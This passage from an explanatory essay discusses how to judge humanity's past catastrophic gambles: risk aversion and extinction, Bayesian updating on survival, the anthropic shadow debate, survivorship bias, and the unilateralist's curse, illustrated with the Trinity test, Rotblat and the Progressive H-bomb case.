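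Risk aversion can also favor extinction, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. Pettigrew imagines that humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a one in 10 million chance of a billion years of misery. Most of the remaining probability is on futures of middling value. On expected value, the happy future easily outweighs the miserable one, because it is a hundred times as likely. With moderate risk aversion, the weight of the happy future shrinks to about three in 100 million, while that of the miserable one grows to 15 in 100 million. Reducing the risk of extinction then makes things worse on balance, and hastening extinction would make them better. Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion, and accepts that many readers will take it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

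Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not cautious themselves. In his example, a climber leading a roped group of eight must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch and cannot consult the others. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should, which suggests that people choosing for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak goes further and recommends caution by default when the others' attitudes are unknown. Mogensen notes that she applies this especially to decisions that mainly affect future people.

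Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious person need not favour extinction. Such a person would do better to work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as building weapons for a great war, would probably also make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew's argument needs a comparison with *all* the alternatives, and so does the argument that a gamble was justified because refusing it was dangerous.

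They also doubt that people should adopt the risk attitudes of those they affect, because a choice can determine who will exist and how cautious they will be. They imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born later, would be sure of a satisfactory life but would grow up risk-loving. Either child's attitude to risk would favour having had the other child.

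Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the climbers' leader should turn back because going on would expose the others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. If they are right, some people who seem to be demanding better odds are really objecting to being put at risk without being asked.

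## What survival shows about how large the risk was

Humanity's survival of a gamble is evidence about how large the risk was, evidence the deciders could not have had when they chose. Bayes's rule gives the strength of that evidence. It multiplies the probability each hypothesis about the risk had before the gamble by the probability of surviving if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

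Suppose someone thought beforehand that a gamble was equally likely to carry a 1 percent or a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. Humanity would survive 99 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second. Survival therefore raises the probability that the risk was 1 percent from 50 percent to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50), or about 66 percent. That still leaves about a one-in-three chance that the risk was 50 percent. Averaged over both possibilities, repeating the gamble would carry a risk of about 17.4 percent, slightly higher than the one-in-six risk in a round of Russian roulette.

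A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. For survival, the ratio between a 1 percent risk and a 50 percent risk is 0.99 / 0.50, or about 2. Between a risk of one in 1,000 and the one in six risk of a revolver with one bullet, it is 0.999 / 0.833, or about 1.2. Someone who initially thought those last two risks equally likely should be about 55 percent confident in the smaller one after a survival, so surviving once is only weak evidence that a gamble was fairly safe rather than reckless. Survival is strong evidence only against risks high enough to make it surprising. It is about six times as probable with a one in 1,000 risk as with five bullets in the revolver, and about 100 times as probable as with a 99 percent risk.

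A catastrophe would tell us much more about the size of the risk than survival does, because it is about 167 times as probable with the revolver as with the one in 1,000 risk. But nobody would be left to draw the conclusion.

In 600 imaginary worlds where somebody fired the revolver, five times as many worlds survived with one bullet in it as with five. If one bullet and five bullets were equally common, a survivor who doesn't know how many their world's revolver held should therefore think one bullet five times as likely.

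### Fixed facts and repeated chances

How much one escape shows about the risk also depends on what people were unsure about. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, describes a dinner party at which every guest has to play a round of Russian roulette. In one version, each revolver is either fully loaded or empty, so a guest who lives can be certain that a second round would be safe. In the other, every revolver has bullets in half its chambers, so a guest who lives learns nothing about the next round. The guests could infer the same things if they fired into the ground and went home when the gun went off, so Dynomight concludes that the possibility of dying does not explain the difference between the two versions.

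The danger that the Trinity test would ignite the air was close to that of a revolver that is either fully loaded or empty, since the physics was already fixed. Even someone who had thought ignition 90 percent likely should have concluded a few minutes after the test that bombs of that size would not cause it. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like a half-loaded revolver, because the same confrontation might end differently on another day.

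People are usually unsure of the chance itself, and how much survival should change their estimate depends on how unsure they were. Dynomight starts from an average estimate of a 1 percent risk of nuclear war each year and asks how much 62 years without one should lower it. If the person thought yearly risks anywhere from 0 to 5 percent were possible, the estimate falls to about 0.64 percent. If they were confident that the risk was very near 1 percent, it falls only to 0.986 percent. Dynomight thinks nobody could be that confident about something as complicated as nuclear war, so the estimate should come down a bit.

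Dynomight also imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and then announces that it is perfectly safe. The juggler has some evidence for this, but it is far too weak to outweigh the strong reasons to think juggling chainsaws is dangerous.

### What eighty safe years would show

Repeated survival is stronger evidence. If a danger carries the same risk *p* every year, and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of 80 safe years is (1 − *p*)<sup>80</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3.7 percent. Statisticians would call 3.7 percent a 95 percent upper bound on the yearly risk, because any higher risk would have had less than a 5 percent chance of leaving such a clean record. (It does not follow that the risk is 95 percent likely to be below 3.7 percent, since that also depends on what was likely beforehand.)

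| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 safe years | Chance of catastrophe in the next 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

The record all but rules out a yearly risk of 10 percent. But it is only about twice as probable with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as with one of 1 percent, and those two risks imply very different futures. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 safe years.

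Even the 3.7 percent bound assumes 80 separate trials. If the danger arose only during three crises and the other years were harmless, the record contains three trials, and the same calculation limits the risk to about 63 percent per crisis. If the risk has been rising, because weapons have spread or a technology has become more powerful, the early years are weak evidence about the present. Records usually also include evidence besides survival, such as nuclear near misses, which can show that a danger was closer than a list of peaceful years suggests.

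### The anthropic shadow

These calculations treat survival like any other observation, but nobody could have observed extinction, and some researchers think this undermines the whole method. An observation selection effect is a limit on what can be observed that arises because observers can exist only under certain conditions. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could find in their own history, because those catastrophes would have left nobody to find them.

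*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) set out a simple model of the effect, and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed it further. In the second paper's example, there is a 0.5 chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in a million years of human evolution, and humans have a 0.1 chance of surviving it. Out of 200 such planets, about 100 have no eruption, and humans survive on all of them. The other 100 have an eruption, and humans survive on only about ten. Survivors on the 110 planets that still have people therefore find an eruption in one history out of 11, or about 9 percent, although the true chance was 50 percent, which is 5.5 times as high.

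The factor grows as the event becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive an eruption, no survivor would ever find evidence of one, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. But in their formula, the factor is never greater than one divided by the chance of surviving. For a disaster that humanity would survive nine times in ten, this bias could throw off an estimate from history by at most about 11 percent.

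They expect the bias to affect dangers that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still poorly understood, and whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes are their best example. We could not discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, because we would not be here, so the absence of such an impact from the record does not by itself reassure them. Telescopes can provide evidence without this bias. We can estimate the chance that a passing star will wreck the solar system by observing nearby stars, and that evidence doesn't depend on Earth having escaped such an event.

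The shadow also affects the collider debate. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders could not trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They reasoned that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and Moon with greater energies for about 4.5 billion years, and both were still there. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should not reassure us, because both would still be there in any history that contained someone to make the argument. They say the safety review of the Large Hadron Collider makes the same error, since it also appealed to the age of the solar system.

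### Looking for evidence outside the shadow

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) also argue that catastrophes could typically sterilise a region of space every 10,000 years and we could still be here, if our planet had been extremely lucky. They therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on our luck.

Other planets and stars provide evidence about the risk from black holes and strangelets. No other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and we would probably have survived to notice if one had. Many stars are even older. The risk of vacuum decay is harder to assess because the decay travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet before it reached them too.

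Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to limit how frequent vacuum decay could be. If decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and nearly all civilisations would arise on planets that formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* by *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>, the chance that a region is still intact at that time if catastrophes come once every τ years on average. The result is the distribution of formation dates observers should expect. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 percent of observers would be on a planet as young as ours. At 99.9 percent confidence, the lower limit on τ is 1.1 billion years.

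They then applied this to colliders. If nature produces the dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as a collider does, the collider's risk of destroying the Earth is below one in a trillion a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) objects that Earth's formation date is informative only about catastrophes that also stop planets from forming. Other dangers, such as asteroid strikes, begin only once a planet exists, so early and late planets face the same odds, and a late formation date is not evidence about the size of the risk. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which does prevent planets from forming.

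Kent also disputes the figure for colliders. He argues that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review showed only that the collider's risk was less than a tenth of the natural risk, which would make the limit 100 times weaker. Even one in a trillion may not be reassuring, because with the 10<sup>17</sup> future lives Kent used in his earlier work, it amounts to an expected loss of 100,000 lives a year.

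### How long our species has lasted

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate limits on the natural risk of extinction directly from how long humans have survived. They assume a constant yearly rate of extinction from natural causes, μ, so that the chance of lasting *t* years is *e*<sup>−μ*t*</sup>, a variant of the formula behind the 80-year bound. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Our species would have had about a 10 percent chance of lasting that long if the natural risk were one in 87,000 a year, and about a one in a million chance if it were one in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are modestly confident that the risk is below the first figure and nearly certain that it is below the second. If they count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, the limit they hold with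 modest confidence falls to one in 870,000.

Our ancestors may have needed a long time to become capable of dating fossils and estimating risks. If so, anyone who can do these things will find a long history of survival, even if extinction was likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this possibility in four ways. When the ability depends on a single lucky step that could happen at any time, their limits on the extinction rate change by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step is. If extinction came every 1,000 years or so, the few lineages that managed the step would have done so very early, and would look back on a short history. Our long history is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate.

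The bias becomes severe only if observers take a nearly fixed time to emerge, close to 200,000 years, and so cannot appear early. They find this implausible. If extinctions happened every 10,000 years on average, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about one in 500 million, and it seems overconfident to say that science developing early was less likely than that. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

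The limits also fit evidence that depends much less on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and fossil estimates of the mammal extinction rate go no higher than about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. But none of this helps someone defending a gamble with a new technology, because the limits cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly exclude nuclear weapons and other human-made risks.

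### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that these corrections are a mistake because survival is ordinary evidence. He thinks that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that whether we could easily have had different evidence does not matter in itself.

In one of Thomas's examples, Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she catches only fish longer than six inches. She can normally infer little from this about whether the pond has small fish. Catastrophes seem analogous, since we could not find a fatal one in our past. But suppose Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The big holes are then good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so the difference must come from what she can infer from the holes. Thomas thinks our existence so late in history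 is like the holes in the designed net, because we can infer something about the danger from it.

In Thomas's main case, Supervolcano, Earth has one inhabitant in each generation until life ends. Before each generation, there is a chance *P* of an eruption, and life has a known chance *Q* of surviving each eruption. Jack lives after many generations. He doesn't know *P*, but he learns from the rocks how often eruptions have happened and that none ended life. Thomas argues that Jack should be confident that *P* is close to the observed frequency, for the same reason that someone who has flipped a coin many times should be confident that its chance of heads is close to the share of heads so far.

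He makes three claims about Jack's evidence:

1. Life's long survival is evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare.
2. Given that life survived, the frequency Jack finds is evidence for a true rate higher than that frequency.
3. The two effects cancel, so Jack should end up close to the frequency he found.

A small calculation shows the cancelling. Suppose the chance of surviving an eruption is still 0.1 and Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods. He compares a true rate of one in two, which the 5.5 factor would suggest, with a true rate of one in 11, the rate he sees.

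| Jack's evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Rate supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fatal in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given nothing fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

Once Jack knows that nothing fatal happened, finding an eruption makes the higher rate more likely, but not by enough to offset how unlikely he would have been to survive 11 periods at that rate. The final ratio of 72 to 1 is exactly what he would get from comparing two possible biases of a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips, and the chance of surviving an eruption does not affect it.

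Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it answers a different question from Jack's. If Jack knew that the true rate was one in two, he should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in 11, because histories with few eruptions are more likely to have survivors. But Jack knows the frequency and wants to infer the rate, and it doesn't follow that he should multiply the frequency by 5.5.

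Thomas diagnoses the mistake as a form of base-rate neglect, which means focusing on new evidence while forgetting how likely the hypothesis was before it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a test misses 1 percent of cases but never gives a false alarm. Of 1,000 such patients, about ten sick patients and one healthy patient will test negative. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but a patient who gets one is still about 91 percent likely to be sick. Similarly, the eruptions Jack finds are evidence for a higher rate, but his long survival had already made a very low rate much more likely.

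The same reasoning applies when nobody could survive an eruption. Jack will then find no eruptions, and Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that they are very rare. An estimate of zero will probably be too low, but the same would be true of a coin's chance of heads after 1,000 tails in a row, and nobody thinks that estimate needs an anthropic correction.

Thomas makes the same criticism of the other two papers. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues correct for selection, they take it as given that humans became observers and then ask what 200,000 years of survival adds. Thomas argues that becoming observers after a long wait is also evidence of a low extinction rate, and that counting it restores their original limits exactly. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise take the evolution of observers as given. Thomas calculates that if they counted the full 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay, their 95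 percent limit would rise from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years. In both cases, his view makes the natural danger look smaller.

### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

A defender of the anthropic shadow might object that a coin is a bad comparison because nobody's existence depends on how it lands. Thomas responds by changing the coin example into the volcano example in small steps.

He begins by supposing that the person flipping the coin has a dog, which has a known chance of barking each time it sees heads. The dog never barks. Once the person has counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence about the coin's bias, because the chance that the dog stays quiet through four heads, for example, is the same whatever the bias. Heads represent eruptions, and barks represent fatal ones.

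Next, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives at the same time as Jack but on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She knows everything he knows about Earth's history. She would have survived to see a fatal eruption on Earth, so her own survival doesn't skew her evidence, and Thomas thinks she should take the observed frequency at face value. It is then unclear why Jack shouldn't do the same. They can share all their evidence about volcanoes, and each can know "I am either Jack or Jill". The only other relevant evidence is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either could learn anything from that about how often volcanoes erupt.

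Self-locating evidence is evidence about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like. A critic who thinks Jack and Jill should reach different estimates has to reject the assumption that, given everything they share, one is equally likely to be Jack or Jill whatever the eruption rate. Thomas has argued elsewhere that rationality requires this assumption. He adds that a critic who merely considers it optional still has not identified anything about Jack's position that would favour a higher rate.

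Another critic might accept that Jack and Jill should agree, but deny that either should treat the volcano like a coin. This critic has to reject a different assumption, that people should match their confidence to the known chances even when the result affects how many people will exist. There is a serious argument for doing so. Suppose one possible world contains ten people and another contains 100, and a person has no idea which of these people they are. Learning "I am Jacob" is ten times as likely in the small world, so it seems to favour worlds with fewer people. This is the idea behind the doomsday argument that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule about chances and accept whatever it implies about such strange states of ignorance.

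But rejecting the ordinary rule may not bring back much of the shadow. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum discussion opened by Rose (2024), a commenter named Trammell considers a case in which the yearly risk of a fatal eruption is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten, and the world lasts at most two years. Someone alive in the second year wants to know which risk is the true one. Trammell compares the two leading principles of anthropic reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were randomly chosen from some group of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, they also treat their own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. In this case, both principles lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to about 36 percent, the same result as ordinary Bayesian updating.

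Keeping the estimate at 50 percent would take a principle that fixes the moment in history first and then considers only the worlds with someone alive at that moment. Trammell doubts that anyone holds such a principle. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that adding a second planet with the same unknown risk raises the estimate under the self-sampling assumption from 35.7 to 38.5 percent. Trammell attributes this small difference to the doomsday argument, which already raised the estimate before anyone had survived anything. Scott Alexander was more open to the anthropic shadow, since every theory in this area has some strange consequences. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford had earlier concluded, much as Thomas did, that the straightforward way of estimating catastrophic risk is probably fine.

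Related work from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about the origin of life, which raises the same question. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) discusses the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that life on Earth is no evidence that life begins easily, since we had to find ourselves on a planet where it began. One objection is that this argument runs into the problem of old evidence. If we give known facts a probability of 1 on every hypothesis, they could never support a theory. Thomas's critics face a similar difficulty if they treat humanity's survival as given. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that we could not have observed a lifeless world, but denies that this automatically makes the existence of life uninformative.

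*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes that people should update on their existence as the particular observer doing the reasoning, and on how that observer was selected from those who might have existed. Like Thomas, it treats one's existence as evidence. But its method is close to the self-sampling assumption, so it might keep a small difference like the one Finnveden found.

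Thomas has the stronger argument so far. To ignore survival completely, a critic must rely on a rule for self-locating evidence that hardly anyone has defended, while Thomas relies only on the rule people already use for coins. For a single gamble, though, it makes little difference who is right. Ignoring survival gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between the one in 1,000 risk and the revolver, and counting it in full gives 1.2.

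### Ordinary survivorship bias

Survivorship bias means treating cases that got through a selection as typical of all the cases that entered it. Thomas notes that Toby Ord describes the anthropic shadow as an example in *The Precipice*, as people often do, but survivorship bias is real even if there is no anthropic shadow.

In Thomas's example, David looks for ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and observes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he went looking for centenarians and could presumably have found ten even if the diet was bad for most people's hearts. If he had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, he would have excellent evidence that something was keeping them healthy. The ten centenarians might be the same people in both cases, but only the first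 method would have given him ten survivors to study however dangerous the diet was.

The same test applies to evidence about gambles. Someone who defends bold decisions by listing famous ones that paid off is in David's original position, because the list would look much the same if most bold decisions ended badly. A history of lone initiatives that includes only the successful ones has the same fault. Correcting it requires looking at everyone who took a similar risk and counting the failures too, which is possible when failures leave records.

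For gambles with everyone's survival, there are no records of failure to add. But nobody picked our planet from a large collection because it had survived. Thomas says that Jack's situation doesn't exactly match either version of David's study, so he relies on Jill rather than the centenarians to settle it. If he is right, we can legitimately use 80 years of survival on our only planet as evidence, but not ten success stories hand-picked from those years.

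### The estimate and the decision

Suppose a shooter finds a revolver that is equally likely to hold one bullet or five, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. On the shooter's evidence, the risk is 50 percent. If the chamber turns out to be empty, the gun is five times as likely to hold one bullet as five, and the estimate of the risk falls to about 28 percent. A historian can reasonably say that pulling the trigger was probably less dangerous than it had seemed. But the shooter accepted a risk of 50 percent, and the evidence for a lower estimate came only afterward.

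The shooter could have predicted before firing that survival would be good reason to think the gun was safer than it looked, but that was no reason to fire. If the gun went off, the estimate ought to rise to about 72 percent, though nobody would be left to report it. The two results are equally likely, so the higher and lower estimates average out to the 50 percent the shooter started with.

A believer in the anthropic shadow would say that the estimate should stay at 50 percent even after the chamber turns out to be empty, so survival would not help the shooter's defence. On Thomas's view, the estimate falls, but only someone deciding whether to fire the same gun again is entitled to rely on the new figure. Firing again would carry a 28 percent risk, which is still higher than the risk of firing a revolver known to hold one bullet.

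## Asking how many people could have taken the gamble

So far, the shooter has been the only person within reach of the revolver. Suppose instead that it lies on a table in a room of 20 people, any of whom could fire it on everyone's behalf. Nineteen think it over and leave it alone. The twentieth decides that the cure is worth the risk and pulls the trigger. The odds are the same, but this shooter has a reason for doubt that a lone shooter lacks, because 19 other people have considered the same gamble and turned it down.

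*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the unilateralist's curse, which is the tendency for someone to take a harmful initiative when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it alone. In one of its examples, each of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the whole planet cools by almost a degree.

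### The highest estimate decides

In their model, each of *N* agents wants to act only if the initiative would do more good than harm overall. Nobody knows its true value, *V*. Each agent has an estimate, which is *V* plus a random error that is independent of everyone else's. *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If *V* is negative, an agent holds back as long as their error is smaller than −*V*. All *N* agents hold back with probability *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one of them acts is:

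P = 1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about an 84 percent chance of holding back.

| Agents able to act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

The group in this model goes wrong because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. This happens even though no agent is selfish, and none is biased, since each error is as likely to be too low as too high. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins it, and so probably pays too much, even if the estimates are right on average. Unlike a bidder who overpays with their own money, an agent who takes a mistaken initiative harms everyone.

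Larger groups can be wiser if they go by the average estimate, which tends to get closer to the truth as independent estimates are added. The highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows. With the errors in the table, it is on average 1.16 too high for five agents and 1.87 too high for 20.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the group's bias towards acting. They describe three ways to follow it.

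One is deliberation. If the 20 nations share their data and reasoning, they may disagree less. But agents don't always know who the others are, and people can still disagree after hearing the same evidence. When the question is whether to publish a dangerous discovery, explaining it to everyone who could have made it might itself reveal it too widely.

An agent who can't talk to the others can adjust their own estimate instead. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than an item seems to be worth, because winning means everybody else thought it was worth less. Similarly, an agent's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so the agent should ask what the initiative is likely to be worth if theirs is the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate should be before an agent acts on it, assuming that the true values of initiatives vary around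 zero about as much as the errors do. The best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. If four agents use a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of them takes an initiative worth −1 falls from 50 to about 9 percent, but they would still take one worth +1 about 94 percent of the time.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why this adjustment is harder than it sounds. Suppose several scientists could each publish a risky paper. One who favours publishing might reason, "If nobody else would publish, they must all think it's a bad idea, so I should keep quiet." But if they all reason this way, they will all keep quiet whatever they think, and their silence will no longer be evidence against publishing. One solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. In the post's example of 15 scientists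 whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, the best rate is about 15 percent. They would then publish a harmful paper about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they all followed their impressions and less than 2 percent if they decided by majority vote.

The third remedy is for agents to defer to a group decision, which lets them keep their own opinions about the initiative. Even a rule that the tallest agent decides would remove the group's bias, although few people would accept it. Bostrom and colleagues prefer that agents follow existing laws and customs that restrain lone action, or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, agents could instead act only if they expect that a majority would agree. American microbiologists made a collective decision in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until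 a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for the work in February 1975.

The next table compares these remedies for five agents, using the same errors as before. The best threshold for five agents is about 1.13.

| Rule | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Initiative worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts on their own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Anyone acts if their estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
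| The tallest agent decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Agents average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Cautious agents will miss a few opportunities. If they can try a good initiative later, delaying it may not matter much. But if the initiative would have removed a greater danger, mistakenly refusing it could also be fatal.

### What the others' restraint shows

Someone judging a past gamble can use the same reasoning. Suppose five people could have taken it, each independently had a 75 percent chance of judging it correctly, and the gamble was equally likely beforehand to be good or bad. Four thought it was bad and held back, while the fifth thought it was good and went ahead. The fifth opinion cancels one of the others, which leaves three against. Each of these makes it three times as likely that the gamble was bad, so the odds are 27 to 1 that it was bad, and the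 chance that it was good is about 3.6 percent.

Suppose the gamble turns out well. If good gambles always turn out well and bad ones have a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance that this one was good rises only to 4.4 percent. The rise is small because four in five people who take such a bad gamble will also look vindicated. The good result is evidence that the gamble was good, but it is far too weak to outweigh the judgement of the four people who held back.

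The size of the group also affects how a judge should read the actor's own records. Suppose the nation that released the sulphates estimated their value at +1. If this was the highest of 20 estimates, and the judge has no other evidence, the best guess is that the true value was about −0.9.

These calculations depend on why the others held back. If four people declined because they all trusted the same adviser, they may amount to only one independent opinion. That opinion would cancel out the actor's, leaving a 50 percent chance that the gamble was good. People who never considered the gamble provide no evidence against it. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people may be unable to act only because they decided long ago that the initiative was a bad idea and never developed the means. A judge who counts only those who were in a position to act will overlook them.

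An *ex ante* verdict also has to consider what the actor knew about the other people who could have taken the gamble. Someone who knew that others had examined it and refused should have taken their refusal into account. Someone who knew only that others could act should still have allowed for the possibility of being the most optimistic among them. But an actor who had no reason to think anyone else was in the same position can't be faulted for ignoring the others. The unilateralist's curse adds little to the verdict on the Trinity test, because nobody outside the American project had a bomb to test in July 1945.

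### Rotblat and the *Progressive*

The physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of several people who could have started work on an atomic bomb in 1939. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls thinking of the bomb in Poland that February, after his experiments showed that splitting uranium released spare neutrons. He tried to put it out of his mind, but worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. When war broke out in September, he decided work on a bomb should begin, so that the threat of retaliation could deter Hitler from using one. By the end of the year he was doing experiments in Liverpool. Bostrom and colleagues treat his decision to confide in colleagues as the unilateral act that triggered Britain's bomb project.

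Rotblat's case only partly fits the model. In the model, an initiative has the same value whoever takes it, and the others' restraint is a reason for caution. Rotblat thought the value of a British bomb depended on whether Germany was building one, and he couldn't treat German silence as a sign of restraint because Germany would also have kept silent about a secret bomb project. He later concluded that his fear was groundless, and resigned from Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their project. What he learned later does not make his decision in 1939 unreasonable.

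Rotblat's account of Los Alamos also gives a reason not to infer too much from what a group does. In the essay excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, he reports that some scientists agreed the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer a threat, but stayed because they feared for their careers. Others stayed out of curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Counting all of them as independent votes for continuing would be badly misleading. People can also hold back from an initiative for reasons unrelated to its merits.

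In another example from nuclear physics, the American magazine *The Progressive* planned in 1979 to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its editors believed secrecy kept the public from debating nuclear policy properly. Bostrom and colleagues note that probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and that all four had kept it secret. But a government with a hydrogen bomb has a selfish reason not to help others build one, so this silence is weaker evidence about the common good than it first appears.

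The government asked a court to stop publication, and Hans Bethe, who had worked out that the air would not burn, gave evidence for the government. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren found that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but could help a medium-sized country to build the bomb faster. He concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite opinions on the issues. He granted the injunction because of what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might help to cause a nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

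The injunction didn't keep the secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, seven newspapers printed a letter in which physicists identified published sources that revealed it, and another newspaper printed a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, who had disclosed it himself. The government gave up, and the *Progressive* published Morland's article that November. Restraining the magazine was of little use while so many others could reveal the secret. This is a reason to restrain everyone, but it also weakens the complaint against any one of them, since the secret would probably have come out anyway.

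### The objection from history

The principle of conformity seems to do badly when applied to the past. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and call the exercise a "backtest". Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of American decision-making in Vietnam, although most people with access to it presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues found it embarrassing, in an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that their principle also seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church.

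They reply that people may remember lone initiatives mainly when these succeed, which would be survivorship bias. They add that the principle may give a better answer if more people have a say. For example, most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers would have voted against leaking them, but the public might have voted in favour.

Their most important reply is that the curse may have done good by counteracting an even stronger bias towards deference. If scholars in Galileo's time were far too deferential, a tendency towards unilateral action would have brought them closer to the right balance. Whether it would still help today depends on whether people are still too deferential. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists no longer are, since they now win prizes for originality, but the paper offers no measurements.

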